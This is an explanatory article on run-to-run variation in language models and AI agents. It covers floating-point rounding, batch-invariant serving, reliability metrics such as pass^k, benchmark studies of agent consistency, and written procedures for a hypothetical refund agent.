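Language models usually work with much smaller numbers, but they also store them with much less precision. A common format is BF16, which uses 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format:

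- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just over halfway to the next available number, so it rounds up to 1.0078125.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds back to 1.

Real systems often keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such differences smaller without removing them.

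### How a busy server changes the order

Rounding makes output vary only if the order of addition changes from one run to the next. A computer that always added in the same order would always make the same rounding errors.

A server that received exactly the same requests, grouped in the same way, would return exactly the same output. Yuan and colleagues give a common explanation for why output varies: a GPU runs many calculations in parallel and combines the results in whatever order they finish. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab disagrees. Some GPU operations do depend on which part finishes first, but a model generating text does not normally use them. When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results matched to the last bit.

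GPUs are much more efficient when they handle many requests together, so a server gathers the active requests into a batch and computes the next token for all of them at once. Requests join and leave the batch between steps, and its size depends on how busy the server is, so the same request can be grouped differently each time it runs.

A GPU carries out each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, with a small program called a kernel. Kernels divide up the work in whichever way is fastest for the batch size, and this affects the order of addition. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a GPU with two processing units. If the batch contains one row, the kernel splits it between the units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If the batch contains four rows, there is enough work to give each unit whole rows, and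 each unit adds the numbers in its rows from left to right. The sum for a row can therefore depend on how many other rows are in the batch.

Other customers' requests can affect the result only through the size and shape of the batch, not through their content. The order of addition can also change if the server processes a single long request in several pieces, or reuses calculations saved from an earlier request with the same opening.

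In metrology terms, batch size is an operating condition that the customer cannot see or hold fixed. When a customer sends the same request twice to test repeatability, the conditions have usually changed between runs, so the test does not measure repeatability.

### From a rounding error to a different text

A difference in the last digits of a sum passes through the model's layers and can grow on the way. It changes the text only if it changes which token is most probable, which requires the leading tokens to have similar probabilities. Yuan and colleagues show this happening in two runs of the same request at temperature zero. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the text continued with "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it continued with "have".

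From then on, the model is continuing two different texts, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Gond and colleagues measured this with Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again in changing batches, and compared the outputs over 512 tokens. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and in some cases all 512 did. But once a token differed, most outputs diverged almost immediately.

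In his main experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 at temperature zero, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When He repeated the experiment with kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

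Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, and many differences between refund emails would be just as harmless. There are often several equally good ways to word an apology, so near-ties are common. The model should have a clear favorite when deciding whether a cracked lid counts as damage, and a rounding error cannot flip a decision to which it gives 99.9% probability. Rounding errors are most likely to change the decision in borderline cases, such as a photograph that might show either a crack or a scratch.

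If a model reasons in writing before it decides, a harmless difference in wording can lead to a harmful difference later. Two runs that word their first step differently may go on to consider different facts and reach different conclusions.

Yuan and colleagues found that changing the hardware and batch size had large effects on models that reason at length. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, which means the best and worst of the 12 must have been at least 17 points apart. For the two models that did not reason at length, the standard deviation was below 2 points.

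These results used BF16. When Yuan and colleagues switched to FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 was the same in every set-up. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its outputs diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The extra digits make flips rare but don't eliminate them, and FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, the researchers developed LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its outputs diverged.

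Changing the GPU tests reproducibility, because the equipment differs. A shop that moves its agent to newer chips may get different text from the same model with the same settings, even if each server is deterministic on its own.

### Remedies on the server

The simplest way to keep batch size from affecting the output is to process every request alone, but this gives up most of the GPU's efficiency. Engineers have developed several faster methods.

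#### Always adding in the same order

The kernels that made all 1,000 Feynman completions identical are batch-invariant, meaning that a request's result does not depend on the batch size. In the example with four numbers, such a kernel would always compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), even when another order would be faster.

He measured the slowdown from deterministic generation with a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one GPU. Generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. His first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. The improved version therefore took 62% longer than the standard one, which means the server produced 38% less text per second.

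vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode of its own, which an operator switches on with a single setting. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it runs on many NVIDIA chips and on some from AMD and Intel, whereas an earlier version of that page listed only NVIDIA's H-series and B-series. SGLang, another open-source serving program, has a similar mode, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes as building on Thinking Machines Lab's work.

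The mode may not work for a given model and chip even when it is switched on. In a student project, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested the first version of vLLM's mode and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model for which vLLM's developers had claimed success, and the software has changed since. An operator can easily run the same kind of check.

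#### Keeping the order across several GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, and engineers commonly split each layer's calculations between them. Each GPU adds up its own share, and the server then adds the partial sums. Changing the number of GPUs changes where the splits fall and therefore the order of addition, even if the kernels are batch-invariant.

In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) solve this with a fixed tree of additions, so the order doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work. Four partial sums are always added as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). One GPU can do all of it, two can each add one pair, or four can each hold one number and then combine them in pairs.

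The researchers tested the method in 12 set-ups, using one to eight GPUs and batch sizes from 8 to 32. For Qwen3-8B on the AIME problems, the ordinary software produced a different output in every set-up. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to about eight different outputs per problem, and adding the tree reduced it to one. The researchers repeated the test on a second type of GPU but counted different outputs separately for each type, so the result does not show that the two types produce the same output.

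#### Checking and rolling back

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, relies on the fact that most tokens come out the same anyway. It works in four steps:

1. The server generates a group of tokens, for example 64, in the normal fast way.
2. It then runs the model over those tokens again in a batch of fixed size, which always uses the same order of addition. This is relatively cheap because the server can check all the tokens in parallel, whereas it has to generate them one after another.
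3. If all the tokens match, it releases them to the user.
4. If one does not match, it keeps the tokens before the mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there.

Small errors in the intermediate results saved during the fast pass could affect later tokens, so the server also replaces those results with the ones from the check.

The main advantage of LLM-42 is that users can choose determinism for each request separately. In SGLang's deterministic mode, one deterministic request slows down everything in its batch. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which needed deterministic output, the server's speed fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415 with SGLang and 911 with LLM-42.

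#### Padding the batch

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the fast kernels and holds the batch size constant instead. It processes each incoming request alone until the first token is ready, then adds the request to a batch that always has, say, 256 places. If only 200 requests are active, the server fills the other 56 places with dummy entries. At a given batch size, most standard kernels treat every place alike, so a request gets the same result whichever place it occupies. CoRun changes the settings of the few kernels that do not.

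CoRun's padding wastes computation when the server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. It is better suited to large jobs that keep the server busy, such as running thousands of test cases overnight.

Zhao and colleagues support their claim of determinism with a mathematical argument and a test. The test compared 32 prompts run alone and in a batch, for up to eight tokens each, and required both the text and the probability of every chosen token to match exactly. The probability requirement matters because matching text alone would be weak evidence over eight tokens, since the Feynman texts first diverged at the 103rd. The guarantee assumes the same hardware, software, number format and division of work between GPUs.

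### What determinism costs

Some researchers report the slowdown as extra time and others as a drop in throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second. The table converts each figure to both measures, relative to the same software running normally.

| Method and test | Source | Extra time | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant vLLM, Qwen-3-8B | Thinking Machines Lab | 62% | 38% |
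| Batch-invariant SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B | Gond and colleagues | 32–56% | 24–36% |
| Batch-invariant SGLang, Qwen3-8B on four GPUs | Zhang and colleagues | 10–33% | 9–25% |
| The same with tree-ordered addition | Zhang and colleagues | 22–63% | 18–39% |
| Batch-invariant vLLM, three large models, worst case | Zhao and colleagues | 285% | 74% |
| LLM-42, one request in 11 deterministic | Gond and colleagues | 2% | 2% |
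| CoRun, one token for each of 32 requests | Zhao and colleagues | 68% | 40% |

The models, chips and workloads differ between rows, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. In the test behind the CoRun row, for instance, batch-invariant kernels took more than four and a half times as long as the standard ones. Most of these kernels are also fairly new, and their developers expect to make them faster.

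Evidence conflicts on how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs deterministic output. Gond and colleagues report that it was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the eighth. Zhao and colleagues found that it was slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant vLLM.

Discarded work may explain part of the disagreement. In the original tests, LLM-42 had to regenerate at most 11% of tokens. In the later tests, it discarded 18% with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a rounding error in such a model can change which parts process the token, which alters the result much more than a few wrong digits would. Each team compared its own system with a rival's, and the two teams used different models, so an operator would have to test both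 systems on its own workload. Both teams consider LLM-42 attractive when only a small share of requests needs determinism.

That share may be small for a refund desk. For example, the shop could ask for deterministic output when it tests a new version of its instructions and let the wording of everyday emails vary.

### What an API customer can control

All these remedies require control of the server. Many organisations instead use a commercial model that its provider runs, and their software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API). They can use only the controls the provider offers, four of which are relevant to repeatability.

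| Control | What it does | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | at zero, removes chance from the choice of tokens | rounding, and so near-ties |
| Seed | repeats the same sequence of random numbers | rounding, which can move a probability across the number drawn |
| Fingerprint | labels the provider's set-up in each response, so that the customer can notice a change | batch size, which can change while the label stays the same |
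| Pinned version | keeps requests going to one dated version of the model | serving software, chips and batch size |

Not every model offers all four controls. Several reasoning models expose no temperature setting, so their customers cannot use it to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. The controls also vary by model, so a shop should check the documentation for the exact version it uses. It should log each request as its software sent it, because an intended setting may never reach the provider, as happened with the temperature in Khatchadourian's experiments.

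Setting the temperature to zero, fixing the seed and pinning the model version do not control the size of the batch in which the provider processes a request. Unless the provider offers deterministic serving, an API customer who does all three should expect less variation, but not identical text every time.

The customer can measure how much variation remains. The shop could send one refund request 50 times, spread over busy and quiet hours, then count the different texts and the different decisions that come back. Asking for short answers may also help. Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs agreed less often, which makes sense because every extra token is another chance for a near-tie to flip. This is a correlation across tasks, though, and making a model answer without working through a difficult case could make its decisions worse.

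An agent adds more sources of variation because it calls the model many times and its tools may return different results. Figures for single responses therefore do not apply to whole runs.

### One different character

Suppose the shop runs its own server with batch-invariant kernels, and a repeated request produces the same text every time. That guarantee applies only to requests that match in every character, and real refund requests almost never do because their names, dates and order numbers differ. Even rerunning the same case can send a different request if the harness inserts the current time into the instructions.

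If one character of the input changes, the tokens usually change, and the model computes new probabilities for everything that follows. The decision will presumably stay the same most of the time, but determinism does not limit how much the new text may differ from the old. These differences would occur even if the computer did exact arithmetic, with no rounding.

A full stop after "cracked lid" could therefore change the refund, just as the phrase "not in one piece" did for the deterministic agent described earlier.

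## How much AI agents vary from run to run

An agent calls its model several times in one run, and each call can change how the rest of the run goes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt a set of desktop tasks ten times each. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. In other tests, too, agents often fail at tasks they have already completed. The measured variation depends on the metric, and one common metric gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails.

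### Success once and success every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the result of one run does not affect the next. Two measures summarise what happens over *k* attempts:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^k is the probability that all of them succeed: *p*^*k*

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten drafts and keep the one that works. A refund desk pays out after a single run and handles the same kinds of requests all year, so pass^k is more relevant to it.

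Testers calculate each measure task by task and then average over the tasks, so two agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k. In the table, the first agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, so its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%. The second always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest, so its average chance of eight in a row is 90%.

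| Agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks, never on the others | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Always fails | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The second agent is easier to manage because the shop can learn which requests it cannot handle and send those to a clerk. The first agent may fail on any request, so the shop cannot know in advance which ones to send.

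In practice nobody knows *p*, so testers estimate pass^k from *n* runs, of which *c* succeeded. The usual estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, or C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If eight of ten runs succeeded, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Cubing the 80% success rate gives 51%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) credits the usual estimator to Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k in 2024. The framework also separates variation between runs of one task from differences between tasks, which a single average mixes.

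The last column of the table shows a measure from Rabanser and colleagues that is meant to capture consistency separately from success. For one task it is:

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². The score is therefore 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails.

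Small samples inflate the score. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average, because its successes and failures can't split evenly across five runs. The measure also records only success or failure, so an agent that wrongly refunds €72 on one run, €8 on the next and nothing on the third scores a perfect 1 because it failed every time.

### Comparing the steps of two runs

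To compare trajectories, researchers often use edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Rabanser and colleagues and Yagubyan both convert it to a score between 0 and 1 and average it over all pairs of runs:

sequence similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence)

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the mix of actions, which is each tool's share of the calls, regardless of order. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the gap between two mixes, so it is 1 if the mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

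Suppose a normal refund run looks up the order, fetches the policy and pays. The table compares it with three other runs.

| The other run | Sequence similarity | Similarity of action mix |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the policy before looking up the order | 0.33 | 1 |
| Never fetches the policy | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Pays twice | 0.75 | 0.98 |

The harmless change of order has the lowest sequence similarity, and the double payment has the highest. These scores measure how much two runs differ, but not whether the difference matters.

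Yagubyan measures agreement between the arguments of two calls as the number of name-and-value pairs they share, divided by the number of distinct pairs in either call. If two payment calls have the same order number and currency but amounts of €80 and €72, they share two of four distinct pairs and score 0.5. They would also score 0.5 if the amounts matched but the currency was "EUR" in one call and "eur" in the other.

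### How often agents repeat a success

Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and ran every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline customers who want refunds, cancellations or changes to a booking. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

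They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, which removes deliberate randomness but not the rounding effects described earlier. Reasoning models ran at their default settings.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents were generally more consistent on τ-bench, perhaps because it gives them a limited set of tools. This is mildly encouraging for refund desks, which work similarly. Some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks, probably because they failed every time. Costs also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. An earlier preprint misstated how outcome consistency was calculated, so the conference version is the better one to use.

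The study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, also covers 15 agents on two benchmarks. The 15 models in the study do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested both on 18 tasks in which an agent experiments with the pins of an unknown circuit and tries to rebuild it. Each model attempted every task twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both times on five tasks without guidance about the circuit's function and on seven with it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both times on six tasks in either case. Without guidance, each model's two scores on the same task differed by about 15 or 16 percentage points on average. Rebuilding circuits is very different from handling refunds, but the test shows that runs of the newest models can still differ a great deal.

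*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) is closer to an operational decision, because its agents had to give a yes-or-no answer from data on whether financial returns could be predicted. Each agent analysed the same data three times. For the models the study calls Opus, Sol and Terra, all three conclusions matched in 70% to 85% of samples. For Qwen3-32B, they matched in 45% of samples with no real pattern and only 15% of samples with a faint one. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. There were only 20 samples of each kind, so these percentages are rough.

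An agent's average score can be steady even when its results on individual tasks are not. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times through the same 32 test cases. The standard deviation of its overall quality score was only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Yet the agent passed only 15 cases in all five runs and failed one in all five. It passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three.

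Steady average results across runs are enough for a reviewer who works from samples, but an agent's answers to some requests still vary, so a customer who repeats one of those requests could get a different answer.

### Stable tools and changeable arguments

In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run, but the order of those actions varied much more than the mix. The researchers call this pattern "what but not when".

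Yagubyan examined the calls more closely in a smaller study of six older models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model did each of 19 office tasks ten times, such as finding an email or scheduling a meeting, for a total of 1,140 runs. Sequence similarity averaged 0.87, while agreement between arguments averaged 0.69. Yagubyan used the same formula for sequence similarity as Rabanser and colleagues, but Yagubyan's tasks were much shorter, typically needing two or three calls, so a high score was easier to reach.

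Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, such as "Get me ready for the investor call." Sequence similarity was 0.79 on these tasks and 0.89 on the others, while agreement between arguments was 0.52 on the vague tasks and 0.72 on the others. The next section discusses clearer instructions as a remedy.

Agents failed more often when their sequence of tools varied between runs. Yagubyan grouped runs by model and task, then split the groups by how similar their sequences were. In groups with a similarity score of at least 0.90, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% in the rest. If this holds more widely, a shop could use variation as a warning sign without knowing the right answer. It could run the agent several times on a type of request, record the tools it usually uses, and send runs that depart from them to a clerk.

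Part of the link between instability and errors comes from the scoring. Yagubyan counted a run as wrong if it left out a required tool, and leaving out a tool in some runs but not others also lowers the sequence similarity. Hard tasks may also cause both instability and errors. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps and suggests monitoring only those steps. But when most runs have two or three steps, there are few later steps where a first difference could occur.

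The study also used only three or four tasks of each kind, one set of standing instructions and one temperature setting, 1.0. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so real systems would probably add variation. A program graded the runs by looking for expected tools and text patterns, and no one checked a sample of the results by hand.

### Larger models and longer tasks

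Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models give more consistent results. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and therefore varies more in which one it uses. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4.1-mini had the highest sequence similarity, at 0.92, but the full-sized GPT-4.1 was close behind at 0.91.

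*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found the opposite for agents that diagnose failures in running software. The researchers ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times on each case. Luna solved about a third of the cases in some attempts but not in others, while Sol did so for only 7% to 8%. Sol's main advantage was consistency, since it solved only slightly more cases than Luna at least once in three attempts.

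These findings can both be true. A model that solves nearly every case, or almost none, has little room to vary. In *ChiProgramBench*, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max each had similar scores in both trials only because the scores were near zero. Buyers comparing models should therefore look at consistency and success rate together, preferably on their own tasks.

Task length may predict how much an agent varies between runs better than model size does. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, a run of three steps succeeds 97% of the time and a run of 30 steps only 74%. *ARIA* (2026) tested an agent that checks the entertainment systems in cars, running six scenarios five times each, and the results fit this pattern. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps came out the same every time, while those with more than seven were less stable. The agent did not always finish a scenario, but when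 it did, it reached the same verdict each time. This variation is relatively safe, because a run that stops with an error is easier to notice than one that completes a payment for the wrong amount.

Variation between runs can be more dangerous in office work. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) scores agents from 0 to 1 on tasks in business software, where an early choice affects what the agent can do later. On one expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, so a tester who ran each model once could have ranked either one higher.

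### Randomness, ambiguity and changing plans

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible reasons an agent sometimes fails at a task it can do: randomness during the run, vague instructions, and differences in the agent's plan. They changed one factor at a time on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and ran each task three times under each condition.

To test the effect of the models' randomness, they ran three smaller models with a temperature of zero and batch-invariant kernels, the same remedy that made the Feynman texts identical. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. All three models still succeeded more often in single runs than in three runs in a row. Since the models' output was deterministic, the remaining differences presumably came from the desktop, for example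 a window that took longer to open. Also giving the models a fixed plan returned Qwen to about its original level and brought little further improvement for the other two.

The researchers tested larger models on the other factors. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
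| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same with a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 most, raising its share by about 12 percentage points. But the researchers wrote those instructions with the help of the program that marked the tasks, which ordinary users rarely have, so some of the gain may come from telling the agent how it would be judged.

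Plans based on earlier runs helped GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 but made Claude less reliable at first. The researchers suspect this happened because Claude often used code to do its work, and their system for reviewing earlier runs could not easily detect the code's effects. The method also required a record of which earlier runs had succeeded.

The experiments show that making the model deterministic, the remedy engineers focus on most, is not enough to make an agent repeatable in a changing environment. They do not show how much of the variation each cause explains. The effects differ between models and may overlap, since an agent with a vague instruction is also more likely to change its plan.

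The figures also allow a comparison between a real agent and the two imaginary ones in the first table. GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of its runs on the original tasks. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have solved only 19% of them three times in a row. It actually solved 45.4% three times in a row, which means that many of its failures were concentrated in particular tasks that a user could learn to avoid.

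### Comparisons based on one run

Most published scores for agents come from running each task once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested how reliable these scores are by collecting 60,000 trajectories from three models and two harnesses on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

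A reported gain of two or three points over an older agent may therefore be due only to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times, calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect the expected difference, and reporting pass@k as an optimistic bound and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

Chance affects scores more when there are fewer tasks or the model is weaker. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, an agent using Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the same set of cases in three attempts. Another agent using the same model solved between 66% and 71%, so either agent could have looked better if each had been run only once.

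Several runs may still be too few to judge one task. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an agent that succeeds five times out of five could still have a failure rate of 45%. A tester would need 228 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 90% chance of handling one kind of request correctly eight times in a row. Five runs per task can support a comparison averaged over a hundred tasks, but they give little evidence of whether the agent can be trusted with any one of them.

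### Different routes to the same result

Pass^k measures only the end state of each run. If every run ends with €80 in the customer's account, it may not matter how the agent got there. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which concerns agents for clinical work, criticizes a study that repeated tasks on simulated medical records for comparing only whether the runs succeeded, and not the values that the agents wrote into the records.

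Auditors have good reasons to prefer agents that take the same steps on every run. Rabanser and colleagues note that different sequences of steps can fail in different ways, so testing the usual sequence provides little evidence about an unusual one. They add that when a coding agent changes the order of its edits, its human teammates find the work harder to review and undo, even if the final code is correct. Consistent steps also make exceptions easier to spot. If 999 refund runs fetch the policy and one does not, a simple program can flag the exception, but if every run is different, none looks unusual.

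Flexibility may also be useful. Rabanser and colleagues let users leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score, and accept that an agent that tries several routes may cope better with obstacles or find a more efficient solution. When the order system is down, for instance, a good refund agent might find the order number in the customer's confirmation email. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that removing randomness makes it harder for agents to adapt to small changes on the screen. Their results only partly support this, because deterministic output made one of the three models less reliable but the other two more reliable.

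For refunds, the auditor's argument seems stronger at some steps than at others. An agent gains little by varying how it pays, and a second payment is expensive to recover. It may gain more by varying how it looks for information, where a detour only takes extra time. A single consistency score for the whole trajectory hides this difference, just as it made the harmless swap look worse than the double payment.

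### Minimum results before deployment

Financial firms may soon have a standard way to use such measures before they let an agent act. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft published for comment in September, presents the profiles as a way to fill the gap that US regulators left when they excluded agents from their guidance on models. Mike Hsu formerly headed the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency, and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors the project.

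A profile describes one deployed agent, including its model version, harness, tools and access rights. It covers how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls surround it. There are three levels of evidence for these claims. At the first, the firm only documents what it believes it has deployed. At the second, the firm tests the agent in the firm's own environment. At the third, a qualified outsider runs the tests.

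The tests at the second and third levels include repeated runs, and the draft takes its measures from Rabanser and colleagues. The firm should set minimum acceptable results, called floors, before the runs begin. An agent that misses a safety floor cannot receive a profile, however well it performs on average. The draft keeps the measures separate so that a high success rate cannot make up for attempts at forbidden actions.

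One of its examples is an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime. The agent's floors include not inventing facts in the reports it drafts and not trying to close a case or contact a customer. The profile lasts one month, or until the model, tools, case types or controls change materially.

Hsu and colleagues give no number for how consistent an agent must be, and they list the number of repeated runs as an open research question. The floors mean little until someone answers that question. An agent that invents no facts in 20 test runs meets the floor, but it could still invent facts in up to 14% of its reports.

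## Written procedures for AI agents

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written, versioned instruction that specifies the steps, decision rules and exceptions for a recurring task. Organisations have long written SOPs so that two clerks would handle the same case in the same way. Agents may need them for the same reason, since vague instructions made agents' tool calls less consistent in Yagubyan's tests.

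A standard operating procedure can set the order of the steps, the thresholds, the exceptions, and when to stop and ask a person, so that an agent doesn't decide these afresh on every run. It also gives reviewers a standard to judge runs against. For example, if an agent paid a customer before looking at the photograph, a reviewer could only call the run odd without a procedure to identify which step the agent skipped and count how many other runs skipped it.

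A standard operating procedure (SOP) should leave out some steps. *ChatSOP* (2024), which describes a way to guide customer conversations, includes only steps that can cause an error if the agent skips or changes them. For example, when a bank invites customers to activate a credit card, its agent must verify the customer's identity before describing the offer. The SOP does not prescribe how the agent answers the customer's questions.

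### From "refund if reasonable" to a rule

Suppose an older version of the shop's policy had only one line on damaged goods: "refund if reasonable". One run might pay €80 for the cracked grinder, another might pay €72, and another might ask for a photograph first, all for defensible reasons. The shop could replace the line with this procedure:

1. Look up the order. If the shop has already refunded it, stop and send the case to a clerk.
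2. Check for a photograph of the damage. If there is none, ask the customer for one and stop.
3. Send the case to a clerk, without paying, if the item cost more than €100, the customer reported the damage more than 14 days after delivery, or the customer mentions an injury.
4. If the photograph clearly shows a crack, a break or a missing part, pay the full price once, with no fee. Tell the customer to keep the item.
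5. Otherwise, pay nothing and send the case to a clerk, with a note of what was unclear.

The limits of €100 and 14 days are the thresholds, the photograph is the evidence requirement, and steps 3 and 5 contain the escalation conditions. Someone still has to judge what is reasonable, but the person writing the rule now does this once, instead of the agent doing it on every run.

| Disagreement between two runs | After the rewrite |
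|---|---|
| One pays €80, the other deducts the fee and pays €72 | gone, because step 4 sets the amount |
| One asks for a photograph, the other takes the customer's word | gone, because step 2 requires one |
| One refunds a €140 coffee machine, the other asks a clerk | gone, because step 3 sets a limit |
| One email says to keep the item, the other to return it | gone, because step 4 decides |
| One sees a crack in a blurred photograph, the other is unsure | remains |
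| One treats "I nicked my thumb on the lid" as an injury, the other doesn't | remains |
| The emails word the apology differently | remains, but is harmless |

"Gone" is accurate only if the agent follows the text, which it may not. Runs can still disagree about the blurred photograph, but the disagreement is less serious than before. Under the old line, one run might have paid the refund and the other refused it. Now one pays and the other asks a clerk, who can still approve it.

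### How a procedure reaches the agent

IT departments call their SOPs runbooks. A runbook might list the steps for restarting a failed payment service. The simplest way to give one to an agent is to paste the whole runbook into the model's standing instructions. *Beyond IVR* (2026) compares customer-support agents that work this way with agents whose software gives them one step at a time, an approach that the next section covers. Software developers often keep an instruction file in the project folder instead, and the harness loads it at the start of every run.

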